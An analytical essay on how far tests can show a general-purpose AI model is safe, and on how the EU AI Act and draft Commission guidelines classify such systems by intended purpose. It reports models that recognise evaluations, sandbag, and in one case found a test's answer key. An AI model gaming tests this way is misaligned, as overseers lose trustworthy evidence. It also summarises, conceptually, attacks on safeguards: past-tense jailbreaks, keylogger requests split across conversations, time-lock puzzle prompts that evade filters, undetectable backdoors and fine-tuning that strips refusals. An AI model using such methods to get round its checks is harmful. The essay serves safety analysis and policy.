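Even a perfectly representative test may be too small to reveal rare failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures. For each test question, they estimate the probability that the model gives a bad answer, which can be well above zero even if the answers sampled so far were fine. The highest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of questions increases, so the researchers fit a line to the ten highest and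 extend it to larger numbers of questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk across 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86 per cent of the misuse cases.

This is useful for a product with many users, but the method needs test questions and real questions to come from the same distribution, and the experiments on misuse simulated attackers who don't adapt. A determined attacker searches for a prompt that works and then reuses it, instead of drawing questions at random. A system with an average failure rate of 0.1 per cent can still fail every time on a particular prompt, so the 3/n rule doesn't limit how often such an attacker succeeds.

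### When a tester fails to bring out an ability

The retailer might instead hire experts to try to make the assistant produce malware. If they succeed and can repeat the result, they have shown that it can. If they fail, the model may lack the ability, or the experts may have missed the right approach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, gives the example of harmful requests that got past a model's safety training after researchers rephrased them in the past tense. The British government's testers got past ChatGPT's safeguards after six hours. If they had given up after five, they would have reported that the safeguards held.

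How much evidence a failed campaign provides depends on how likely it was to succeed. Kaur compares the chance of success against a model that poses the risk with the chance against one that doesn't. If these are 90 and 10 per cent, a single failed campaign divides the odds that the model poses the risk by nine. For a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts, that is about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary benchmark. A campaign that would fail equally often against both models provides no evidence about whether the model poses the risk.

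These percentages are illustrative, and in practice nobody knows them. A tester could estimate the 90 per cent by running the same campaign on a similar model known to have the ability. The developer may have such a model, for instance a version without safety training, but the retailer usually won't.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, some frontier systems have, in the past year, recognised evaluations and adjusted their behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that researchers have observed "sandbagging" in experiments, meaning that a model performs worse in an evaluation than elsewhere.

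Suppose the retailer's model recognises 90 per cent of the 3,000 test conversations and behaves well in all of those, regardless of its normal habits. Only the other 300 are informative, so the upper limit rises to 1 per cent. If the model recognises every test, the tests set no upper limit. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes the general case, in which a model's behaviour depends on a feature that is rare in tests but common in use. If the feature appears in one test conversation in 100,000, 3,000 tests have a 97 per cent chance of missing it entirely, even if half of all real conversations have it.

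Models' ability to tell tests from real use seems to depend on the test. UK AISI (2026), the British institute behind the six-hour attack, asked Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 to classify records of agents at work. Both could distinguish tests designed to tempt them into sabotaging safety research from real use. On ordinary programming tasks, all models did little better than chance. This is reassuring for a shop, because a test chat about a late parcel can look exactly like a real one. But both models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at recognising tests. The result is less reassuring about dispositions such as a readiness to sabotage, because testers have to stage an unusual situation to bring these out, which may reveal that it is a test.

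*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes limiting what testers claim. Its opening example is Claude Opus 4.6, which found the answer key while taking a test of web research. The paper's audit method produces a statement instead of a score, and the statement applies only as far as the model's behaviour in use has been shown to match its behaviour under test. Such a statement is more honest than a score but gives the retailer less to rely on.

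### A rare behaviour and a long prompt

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically what safeguards can't do. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied behaviour that training makes rare but doesn't remove. They treat a model's output as a mixture of two distributions over text,

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

where P₋ produces bad behaviour, P₊ produces good behaviour, and α is the small weight of the bad part before anyone has written a prompt. A prompt that is much more typical of P₋ than of P₊ shifts the weight towards P₋. If each such sentence multiplies the odds by about e^β, then there is a prompt that makes the model behave almost as badly as P₋, and its length in sentences is at most

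(1/β) × [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

where ε is how close to P₋ the behaviour has to come. Because α appears inside a logarithm, making the behaviour rarer helps surprisingly little. If training makes it a million times rarer, the attacker needs about three more sentences when β is 5, and less than one when β is 20. Those are the ends of the range Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models. In an experiment with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, about three sentences were enough, and a standard system prompt delayed the change by about one more.

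The proof assumes that the two parts stay distinguishable however long the text gets, and that P₋ produces bad behavior after any prompt. It doesn't cover filters outside the model. The experiments tested attitudes, such as agreeableness, and Wolf and colleagues scored single sentences. Getting a model to write a disagreeable sentence is very different from getting it to write working malware. The theorem doesn't apply if α is exactly zero, so it supports the distinction between suppression and removal but doesn't show that removal is impossible.

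### Judging a text by its meaning

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) considered filters that block outputs based on their meaning. They started from Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no general procedure can decide from a program's code whether the program will behave in some forbidden way. As they acknowledge, the theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory. But checking real programs for malicious behaviour is also hard, as antivirus developers have found.

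The main result also covers texts of limited length. A user can tell a model to encode its answer, for example by encrypting it, and then decode it themselves. If the filter has access only to the output and not to the code, any harmless-looking text could be an encoded harmful one, so a filter that must never let harmful content through has to block everything.

This requires a filter that can tolerate no errors and a model that can apply the code correctly, which models with a code interpreter can often do. A shop that can tolerate some errors can block replies that look like gibberish and accept the small chance that "your parcel is with your neighbour" is a secret message. The theorem doesn't apply to filters that read the user's instructions along with the answer, though Glukhov and colleagues argue that judging those instructions is hard too.

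Glukhov and colleagues also describe an attack that doesn't require a secret code. Someone who wants a keylogger, a program that secretly records what a victim types, asks in separate conversations for an e-mail inviting people to download an attachment, a function that saves keystrokes to a file, and a function that sends a file to a server. Each request may be innocent, and no filter that checks one conversation at a time can detect that they are connected. But the attacker has to know how the parts fit together, so the model adds least for the most knowledgeable people. They recommend treating defence as a matter of computer security, with access controls and monitoring of users.

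### Backdoors that an inspector can't find

The poisoning experiments described earlier show that backdoors can survive later training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that inspection can also fail to detect some backdoors. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly adds a check for a digital signature hidden in tiny details of an application, such as the last digits of the requested amount. An application with a valid signature gets whatever decision the company wants. Without the secret key, a tester who can only submit applications has no feasible way to find even one that would get a different decision from a model without the backdoor.

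For two simple kinds of network, a company can hide a backdoor even from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Both results depend on the standard cryptographic assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in a reasonable time.

The stronger result doesn't cover large language models, and it assumes a dishonest maker. An outsider who can only slip poisoned examples into the training data has less ability to hide a backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that if a model can learn to recognise a trigger from labelled examples, a defender can learn the trigger in the same way. The defender needs the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used. In experiments with four language models,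 Kaneko found no poisoned backdoor that was both effective and impossible to reconstruct. But a defender who doesn't suspect a backdoor won't have examples of its trigger, and the retailer doesn't have the weights either.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest ways to protect against a backdoor without finding it. The maker could prove that it ran the training honestly, though this takes considerable extra computation. Or the customer could add random noise to each input, which works only if the customer knows roughly how much the attacker changes the inputs. A little further training doesn't remove a signature-based backdoor.

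### Filters that are weaker than the model

Most filters are much smaller than the model they guard, because a company wouldn't want to pay for a second frontier model to read every message. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that an attacker can exploit this difference. The attack uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a fixed amount of computation to solve. The attacker puts a harmful request in a puzzle, then has a text generator write an innocent-looking prompt, using the puzzle in place of the random numbers that normally help choose the words. The model has time to recover the puzzle from the prompt, solve it and follow the request, but a faster filter can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

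A related theorem shows that, for some models, even an output filter that runs longer than the model cannot distinguish harmful answers from safe ones. Both theorems rest on cryptographic assumptions and show only that such models exist. Ball and colleagues concede that the models they construct may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. They cite a 2016 case in which an attacker used a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical to steal more than $60 million through the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

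Their conclusion that filters outside a model can't make it safe is too strong for many products. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, as it is for the message router with its 12 permitted answers. The theorems also don't rule out filters that read a model's internal activations, such as the probe in Anthropic's newer classifiers.

### Accepting some risk

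The four results are all limited to worst cases. They show that some prompt, code, backdoor or model defeats a kind of safeguard, but not how often anyone will encounter it, so a shop's failure rate may still be low. The Ethereum example is a reason not to ignore worst cases altogether, but that thief had $60 million to gain, and someone attacking a shop assistant with capped refunds would gain much less.

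Other industries also sell products they can't prove harmless. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, explains that regulators use the 3/n rule to set an upper limit on the risk of side effects that never appeared in trials. A drug tested on 3,000 patients can therefore reach the market even though a side effect not seen in those patients could still affect one in 1,000, and monitoring continues after launch.

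Self-driving cars show the limits of testing. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability on deaths and injuries. This would have taken existing test fleets tens or even hundreds of years. They concluded that test-driving alone couldn't provide enough evidence, and called for new testing methods and adaptable rules. The rarer a harm has to be, the more testing is needed to show that it is rare enough. A few thousand conversations can show whether a system gives wrong answers about parcels at a tolerable rate, but the tolerable rate for giving instructions for a weapon is too low to measure that way.

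The comparison with drugs understates how hard language models are to test in some respects. Some users search for inputs that make a model fail, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. The model behind the retailer's API may also change next month, whereas a drug's formula stays the same after approval. The 3,000 clean conversations are evidence only about the old version, so the new one would need its own tests.

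### Who can inspect what

Whether premise 4 also holds for anyone other than the downstream provider depends on what each company can examine. The usual position is roughly this:

| | Model's developer | Company that downloads the weights | Company that rents through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Yes | Only if published | No |
| Weights and activations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Retraining to see whether a skill is really gone | Yes | Yes, with enough computing power | Only within the fine-tuning service |
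| Versions without safety training | Yes | Only if published | No |
| The finished product, with its prompt and tools | Only if the customer cooperates | Yes | Yes |

The developer can therefore run most of the tests that distinguish removal from suppression, and can look for warning signs inside the model even when its answers seem fine. The retailer sees only text, so Goldwasser's and Ball's theorems apply most directly to the retailer. Even full access doesn't provide proof, because an inspector who has it still cannot detect Goldwasser's hidden backdoors in simple networks, and an honest developer searching for a rare disposition still has to think of the situation that triggers it.

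But the developer doesn't know what the retailer has built. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that changing a test's format can change measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points, and warns that testing a model directly through its API gives an inaccurate picture of how safe it will be as part of an agent. Even a developer that has tested its model thoroughly can't say whether an assistant with a returns policy, a refund tool and access to the staff mailbox is safe. The retailer can test that combination on its own customers' questions.

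Premise 4 is therefore too strong for everyday failures. The retailer can establish a useful upper limit on how often its assistant invents a rule or gives homework help, and is better placed to do so than the developer. The premise holds for skilled attacks, planted backdoors and dispositions that show only in rare situations, because the retailer lacks the access to rule them out and can't run enough trials. The developer can learn much more about all three, but the retailer has to trust the developer's account of its findings.

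## Classification by intended purpose

The AI Act requires none of these tests from the retailer, because deliveries and returns are not on its list of high-risk uses. Lawmakers had good reasons to classify systems by purpose. They also noticed early that this approach suits general-purpose systems poorly, and the Commission is still working out how to address the problem.

### Why product law starts from purpose

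A glass lens can go into a toy or a surgical microscope, and a badly ground lens does far more harm in the microscope. EU product law therefore starts from what the manufacturer is selling the product for. That purpose determines which rules apply, which hazards the manufacturer has to consider and which checks the product must pass before it goes on sale. It also helps to settle who is responsible, because a manufacturer doesn't normally have to answer for someone who uses the product for a completely different purpose.

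Classifying a product by its intended purpose works well when that purpose roughly matches the product's abilities, as it does for a toy microscope. A retailer's statement that its AI assistant handles deliveries may be true, but an inspector learns little from it about what the assistant can do.

A system sold for every purpose is hard to test because each use requires different tests. Testing a recruitment tool requires comparing its scores across groups of applicants, while testing an exam-marking tool requires a set of exams that have already been marked. The maker of a general chatbot would have to test it for every high-risk use on the list, without knowing which of them its customers intend.

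### From the 2021 proposal to the final Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal distinguished unacceptable, high and limited risks, as the European Parliament's research service notes, and had no separate rules for general-purpose AI. The duties for high-risk systems applied to a company that sold a system for a listed use, but not to one that sold a general system without naming such a use.

In December 2022, by contrast, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on a text that covered any general-purpose system that someone might use for a high-risk purpose. Such systems would have had to meet a version of the high-risk requirements that the Commission was to adapt later. A provider could opt out by explicitly excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, but only if it did so in good faith and didn't have sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the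 system. A provider that learned of misuse had to take proportionate steps against it.

A provider could have made such an exclusion without changing the model. The Council's safeguard relied on the provider being honest about what it knew. Engineers can't measure that honesty, although a court can examine it.

In June 2023 Parliament proposed duties for the makers of "foundation models" (roughly what the Act now calls GPAI models) that would have applied regardless of how the models were later used. Makers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks through design and testing before release.

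The final Act has a chapter on general-purpose models but still classifies systems by their intended purpose, and it drops the Council's opt-out. The Act does not directly state when a system sold for all purposes counts as high-risk, which left the question to the Commission's guidelines.

### Paragraph 12, clause by clause

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address this question mainly in paragraph 12. For example, a software firm might sell companies an office assistant for any kind of written work, and one customer might use it to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use. Under that paragraph, whether the firm has sold a high-risk system depends largely on how the firm described the product.

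The paragraph applies when the firm's materials present the assistant as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions". The materials that count include contracts, terms of service and usage policies, which the Act's definition of intended purpose doesn't name. This makes it harder for a firm to advertise one thing and put another in the contract, but it also gives the firm more places to state a limit.

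The Commission deems the assistant's purpose to include the high-risk uses, making it high-risk, if the firm's materials both present it broadly and fail to "consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses". The firm can avoid this classification by selling the assistant for a narrower job, or by excluding recruitment, credit scoring and the other listed uses throughout its materials.

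In the next sentence, which is the most disputed, the Commission adds that this will be the case "in particular" where high-risk uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable given the system's functionalities and capabilities". The system's abilities matter only here in the paragraph, and the phrase "in particular" leaves their role unclear. On the most natural reading, the sentence picks out the clearest cases among systems that already meet both conditions. A firm that has consistently excluded recruitment would then avoid the high-risk classification even if its assistant ranks applicants very well. On a broader reading, ability and foreseeability are enough by themselves, so almost every general assistant would be high-risk.

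The broader reading is hard to reconcile with paragraph 10 of the same draft, where the Commission repeats that reasonably foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. If every foreseeable use became part of the intended purpose, there would be no foreseeable misuse. The two paragraphs are consistent if a use counts as misuse only once the provider has clearly ruled it out.

Under paragraph 12, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or marketing in practice allow or encourage them. For example, a provider can't forbid recruitment in its contract and then advertise the system for recruitment on its website. The disclaimer fails because the advertising contradicts it, so a disclaimer that matches the rest of the materials seems to work. Some lawyers advise more caution than the wording requires. A briefing in Mondaq's *EU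 AI Act* warns companies not to rely on disclaimers or narrow descriptions if customers are realistically going to use the system for a high-risk purpose.

The paragraph ends with the standard for a valid limit, which is that the provider should describe it "clearly, concretely, and coherently" across all materials. Each of these words concerns the description. The Commission doesn't ask the firm to show that the assistant refuses to rank applicants, or how often it refuses, or what happens when a customer rephrases the request. The possible outcomes are roughly these:

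| | The assistant refuses to rank applicants | The assistant ranks applicants |
|---|---|---|
| All materials exclude recruitment | Not high-risk | Not high-risk, on the natural reading |
| The materials offer it for any written work, without limits | Probably high-risk, though the firm can argue that the use isn't feasible | High-risk |

The top right-hand case is the one that matters for inherited risk, because the model has kept the ability, nothing suppresses it, and the firm has moved the system out of the strict class with a sentence in the manual. Allowing this is slightly more generous than the Council's 2022 opt-out, which would not have applied if the firm had good reason to expect misuse.

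If an assistant's manual rules out recruitment but a customer uses it for that anyway, the customer changes the assistant's intended purpose and can legally become its provider, with all the duties that brings. The exclusion can therefore make the customer responsible for bias in the rankings, though it doesn't reduce that bias.

### The consultation

The Commission's consultation ran from 19 May to 23 July 2026. BSA, the software industry association, objected to paragraph 12 twice. In its July submission, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), BSA argues that paragraphs 11, 12 and 90 together effectively abolish the category of general-purpose systems. It wants the Commission to take contractual limits into account and to give examples of limits that are consistent enough. BSA says responsibility should then lie with the customer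 who chooses a high-risk use, because the provider may be unable to see what customers are doing.

Much of this is compatible with the draft. The Commission's list of relevant materials already includes contracts, and a consistent exclusion seems to work. The request for examples is fair, because a company can't easily tell how many mentions of hiring in its advertising would undo an exclusion.

BSA's September 2026 statement, *Draft Guidelines … Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach*, goes further and asks the Commission to delete the words on feasible and foreseeable uses, because they turn a test of purpose into a test of capability. It says the draft treats a general system as high-risk unless the provider prevents every such use, which it says no provider can technically do. The draft doesn't mention prevention, so BSA is objecting to a stricter rule than the one the Commission wrote.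 Still, BSA is an industry association, and its claim that nobody can reliably narrow a general system is close to what the AI Now Institute told lawmakers in 2023. BSA concludes that the law shouldn't require providers to do so, whereas AI Now concluded that the law should regulate the model.

The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) also raises the objection about foreseeability in its response, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It says the paragraph makes it difficult to tell an intended purpose from a foreseeable misuse, and that uses may evolve in ways no provider can define in advance. DIHK asks only for sample wording, a checklist and worked examples, which would help small firms but would also make the description of limits even more of a drafting exercise.

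DIHK also makes a more interesting proposal, to consider a system's autonomy when classifying it. This would add one aspect of the system's actual powers to a test that now depends on its purpose. But DIHK mainly wants to use autonomy to keep assistive tools out of the high-risk class, which would be a mistake for recruitment. A filter that only recommends rejections to a busy manager has little autonomy but can still keep people from getting jobs.

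CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance* summarises the response of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil-society group. The summary doesn't mention paragraph 12. According to the summary, CDT Europe accepts that general-purpose models may become high-risk when deployed, even if the original provider never intended this. The group wants to know when the company deploying them takes over the provider's duties. It also criticises examples in the draft that seem to let human oversight take a system out of the high-risk class, because people tend to rely too heavily on machine recommendations.

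Abel Dantas, the member of the Act's Advisory Forum who defends the draft, does not object to paragraph 12. He thinks the industry is attacking a version of the paragraph in which any capable model is high-risk. As he reads it, a provider can comply for the high-risk parts, treat the whole system as high-risk, or build a version that "genuinely fences those uses off". He takes the paragraph to require a real exclusion. BSA and Dantas disagree about whether the rule is good, but both read it as imposing a technical requirement, when the text requires only a consistent description.

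A related dispute in the consultation concerned components, such as a document summariser that one firm sells and another builds into a recruitment product. DIHK explains that the Commission would treat the combined configuration as one system if its parts jointly influence a decision about a person. A part that does purely procedural work stays exempt only if it is separable and doesn't feed anything into that decision. BSA objects that the summariser's maker could acquire high-risk duties through a customer's choice, over which it has no control.

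The Commission's approach is sound as a judgement about risk. A summary that leaves out half of an applicant's career influences the ranking, even if the summariser seems minor on its own. The medical-device standard IEC 62304 treats bought-in components in much the same way. BSA has a better case on who should do the resulting paperwork.

As of 20 November 2026, the Commission had not adopted the final guidelines. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), dated 12 November, still refers to the draft. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Paragraph 12 may therefore still change. Even the final text won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

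### Whether providers can fence off a use

Dantas supports his reading with his claim about refusal training. He argues that if ChatGPT can refuse to explain bomb-making, providers can't say they are unable to constrain their models. He doesn't test this. The experiments described earlier give a rough answer about whether such constraints work, but it depends on who is trying to bypass them.

Refusals don't stop skilled attackers. The British government's testers have found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined. But a personnel manager who wants to rank applicants isn't a skilled attacker, and if the assistant declines, she will probably buy a recruitment product instead. How a system treats ordinary requests that happen to be awkwardly worded matters more in her case. Lei and colleagues found that some models turned away nearly all disguised off-topic questions, while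 others answered nearly all of them. A provider with a good model could probably stop most of its ordinary customers from using it for high-risk tasks such as ranking applicants, which is more than the industry's complaint suggests.

It is harder to know what the assistant should refuse. Instructions for a bomb are recognisable from the text. The high-risk uses are defined by who is asking and what happens next, and the text may look the same in harmless cases:

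- An applicant pastes in two versions of her CV and asks which is stronger.
- A careers adviser asks for the weak points of a client's CV.
- A manager pastes in two people's CVs and asks which of them fits the job better.

Only the manager's request is recruitment in the Act's sense. An assistant that refuses to compare any CVs will also turn away the applicant. An assistant that tries to guess the purpose will often guess wrong, and the manager can make this more likely by asking for a score from one to ten for each CV and sorting the scores in a spreadsheet. Marking exams and giving a student feedback on an essay are hard to tell apart for the same reason, as are the uses of the e-mails in Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example.

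Some listed uses are easier to block. A request to identify a stranger from a photo of his face is fairly easy to recognise, whoever makes it, so a provider can train the system to refuse such requests without losing many legitimate customers.

Dantas is therefore right that providers can constrain their models, and BSA is right that they can't exclude every high-risk use. The draft avoids the conflict by requiring only that providers exclude high-risk uses in writing. If the Commission rewrote paragraph 12 to require complete technical exclusion, BSA's objection would become strong, because hardly any general system could comply. A requirement for reasonable and tested safeguards would be easier to meet, and the EU has recently written one for a different purpose.

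### The new prohibitions

The ban on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material in Article 5(1), points (ba) and (bb), has applied since 2 December 2026. Article 5(1a) contains the test for providers. Unless a system's intended purpose is to make such material, the test depends on what the system can foreseeably produce and on its safeguards.

The delivery assistant only writes text, so the ban on images doesn't apply to it. Suppose the retailer also sells swimwear and adds a virtual fitting room, where a customer uploads a photo and a rented image model shows her wearing the chosen item. Recital 12 of the European Union's amendment describes try-on applications as permissible if they don't expose intimate parts or if the person shown has given explicit consent. The fitting room's purpose is innocent and isn't on the high-risk list.

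Suppose a user can upload a colleague's photo, type a few words into the box for fabric and colour, and get a realistic nude. The retailer never intended this, but under Article 5(1a) its stated purpose is not decisive. An inspector would have to ask whether the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make the result foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification. If they do, the retailer may not put the fitting room on the market without adequate safeguards that reliably prevent such images.

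The fitting room has largely inherited its "training" and "capabilities" from the image model. As the product's provider, the retailer is responsible for them, although another company created them. In this one area, premise 1 of the argument has legal consequences even for a system with a harmless purpose.

Capability alone still doesn't trigger the ban, as William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) stresses. The recital states that providers may keep developing the technical ability to generate images. The ban depends on the combination of a foreseeable result and inadequate safeguards. The law firm adds that a provider relying only on contractual terms would struggle to show that its safeguards are adequate, because usage restrictions are only one of the possible measures the recital lists. Under paragraph 12, by contrast, consistent terms appear to be all a provider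 needs.

The amendment measures safeguards against the state of the art, so the requirement to "reliably prevent" the result depends on what good providers can do. It doesn't demand proof that the ability is gone, an absolute guarantee that testing can't give. The provider also has to correct misuse that it observes or that others report. A company can't foresee every trick, but it can respond when somebody finds one, as FoloToy did after the tests of its talking bear.

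Providers must take foreseeable misuse into account, including ways around the safeguards that don't require significant technical modification. That clearly covers clever wording, but it is less clear whether it covers retraining. Qi and colleagues broke a model's refusals with very cheap fine-tuning, which is a technical modification but hardly seems significant in cost or effort. If courts still treat all retraining as significant, a developer that publishes its weights could comply by using safeguards that many users know how to remove. If they don't, publishing the weights of a capable image model becomes legally risky.

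*Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus*, published by the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch in April 2026, anticipated part of this problem, warning that a ban could have unintended effects on open-source AI. It recommended banning only systems whose providers neither put adequate safeguards in place nor take corrective action. The final wording appears stricter because safeguards must both prevent the material and correct misuse, so a provider that does only one may still break the ban. For open-source releases, Recital 12 softens the duty to correct misuse, so that measures only have to be reasonable given how the provider distributes the system.

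The fine for a breach can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. William Fry advises providers to keep a written assessment of what their systems can foreseeably produce, evidence that they have tested their safeguards, and a procedure for handling reports. The retailer would have to produce these for its fitting room, but no comparable duty applies to the delivery assistant.

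The Act could not simply extend this test to all the high-risk uses. A provider can search a system's output for nude images and count how often they appear, but it can't tell a biased ranking from a fair one just by looking at it. Even with images, part of the test depends on consent, which isn't visible in a photo. For systems meant to make intimate images with consent, the recital therefore calls for a distribution method that lets the provider collect and demonstrate that consent. The test would transfer more easily to outputs that are dangerous whoever receives them, such as instructions for a biological weapon.

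### What inherited risk means for the class

High-risk status under the Act is mostly a judgement about what is at stake in a use. It doesn't measure everything that can go wrong with a system, so the delivery assistant can go wrong without being in the wrong class. Dantas describes the idea behind the high-risk list as the machine judging a human being, for instance to decide who gets a job, a loan or a grade. The description fits most of the list, though not critical infrastructure.

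The stakes of a use don't depend on how capable the model is. CDT Europe opposes a suggestion to exempt systems based on linear and logistic regression, which are simple statistical formulas. A formula that scores loan applications has no hidden skills, but it still belongs in the high-risk class because its errors affect who can borrow. The delivery assistant has many hidden skills, but if it does its intended job badly, the worst result is a lost refund. Inherited risk is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for high-risk status, and finding it in a system doesn't show that the system is misclassified.

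Treating every system built on a frontier model as high-risk wouldn't help much either. The message router with 12 permitted outputs would need the same human oversight, data checks and documentation as a recruitment tool, although those requirements are meant for systems that make consequential judgements. The retailer would have a lot of extra work, which would reveal little about whether the underlying model can write malware. The retailer can't establish that through an API anyway.

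Inherited risk undermines the inference from "not high-risk" to "low-risk". An inspector can learn something from a system's intended purpose about how bad an error would be while the system does its job, but very little about how likely it is to do something else. For a toy microscope, that likelihood is small enough to ignore. For a general model given a paragraph of instructions, somebody has to measure it or limit the consequences, and the lowest class requires neither.

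Inherited defects also matter when the Commission decides which uses are high-risk. BSA wants a tool that checks whether an applicant has the required experience to count as performing a narrow procedural task, provided that a recruiter sets the criteria and reviews the result. If the Commission agreed, the strict rules could cease to apply to the tool. But bias can enter when a system recognises experience, as it did in the occupation classifier that Steed and colleagues trained, and the recruiter who reviews the results may never look at the applicants the tool left out. On this point, the technical evidence supports CDT Europe's view that a system which materially influences a decision should stay in the high-risk class.

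Under the Act, the Commission reviews the list of high-risk uses every year and can add to it, but it can't use this power to respond to a change in what a system can do if the system's use stays the same. If the retailer connects its delivery assistant to a browser and the staff mailbox so that it can trace lost parcels, the assistant gains most of the powers that made the agents of 2026 hard to contain. Its class doesn't change, because its purpose is still deliveries and returns.

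## Duties on the model and along the supply chain

The AI Act puts duties on companies other than the retailer, which addresses some of the risk that isn't apparent from the delivery assistant's purpose. The model's developer has duties regardless of what its customers build, and a company that repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use takes on a provider's duties.

### What every model developer owes

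Article 53 gives every provider of a GPAI model four duties, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) summarise. The provider must:

- keep technical documentation that the authorities can request;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand it;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
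- publish a summary of the training content.

None of these duties requires the developer to make the model safer. The second duty is the most useful to the retailer, which can't see the training data or the weights and so depends on what the developer tells it.

Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and basic technical information are exempt from both documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk. The Commission reasons that such releases are already transparent. But a company that downloads the weights can't tell from them whether somebody poisoned the training data.

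A company can also acquire these duties without changing a model. If a developer supplies its model only outside the EU and clearly excludes its use in the EU, a company that still builds the model into a product for the EU market counts as the model's provider.

### Extra duties for systemic risk

Article 55 also requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral have committed to it, according to *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), a guide by compliance professionals.

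Signatories must always examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; humans losing control of a model; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Their tests must draw out at least as much ability as a relevant attacker could, and match the tools and software that customers are likely to use with the model. Signatories must normally also give independent evaluators access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards.

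The retailer can't run any of these tests, but under the Code someone with far better access does. This partly addresses premise 4, that a downstream provider can't verify the absence of a risk. However, the full report goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the model rules, and the retailer may see only a summary.

In its guidelines, the Commission also takes a position close to premise 2, that narrowing suppresses a risk without removing it. A developer whose model exceeds 10^25 training operations can contest its systemic-risk classification by arguing that the model's capabilities fall short of the frontier, but not by arguing that safeguards make it safe. In the Commission's view, a model with such safeguards "still poses systemic risks" that need continuous attention. Under the draft guidelines for systems, by contrast, a consistently worded exclusion can keep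 a general assistant out of the high-risk class.

Many ordinary faults are covered by neither set of rules. Suppose the model tends to invent returns policies. The Code mentions unreliability and bias as possible sources of systemic risk, but a systemic risk has to be specific to frontier capabilities, and weaker models invent policies too. The rules for the assistant's risk class don't prohibit this either. Consumer law may help the customer, but the AI Act gives nobody in the supply chain a specific duty to find and fix this fault.

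### When a system's purpose changes

Article 25 sets out who becomes the provider when somebody changes an AI system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains the article's two main cases. Schnurr wrote it for the think tank CERRE, in a series that had support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft.

A change of purpose can make an ordinary system high-risk. In Schnurr's example, a company licenses a general chat system, sends it a job description with a batch of CVs, and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk recruitment system, even though it hasn't altered the chat system's code or weights.

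The other case is a "substantial modification" of a system that is already high-risk. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the initial conformity assessment (the check it must complete before sale) and it affects the system's compliance or purpose. The modified system needs a new assessment, and if another company made the change, that company becomes the provider.

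The rule on changes of purpose works well for deliberate changes but less well for gradual ones. Schnurr describes a personnel department that ranks applicants by hand but uses a general assistant to summarise their CVs and compare their skills. It's unclear whether this makes the employer a provider, and a low threshold would make many ordinary users providers. He thinks the rule is poorly suited to agents, because an agent connected to a company's information systems may start contributing to high-risk decisions without anyone having deployed it for that purpose.

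If the vendor of a recruitment tool replaces the general-purpose model inside it, the change may count as a substantial modification, depending partly on what the vendor foresaw in the original assessment. Vendors therefore have a reason to define that assessment broadly, but an assessment that covered every future model would provide little evidence about the one in use.

Schnurr's hospital example shows that risk can also pass between finished systems. One system rates patients' surgical risk, and another uses the rating to set the sensitivity of its alarms. The rating system's vendor improves the ratings for elderly patients under a plan it declared in advance, so the update probably isn't a substantial modification. The alarm system may now perform worse, even though nobody has changed it.

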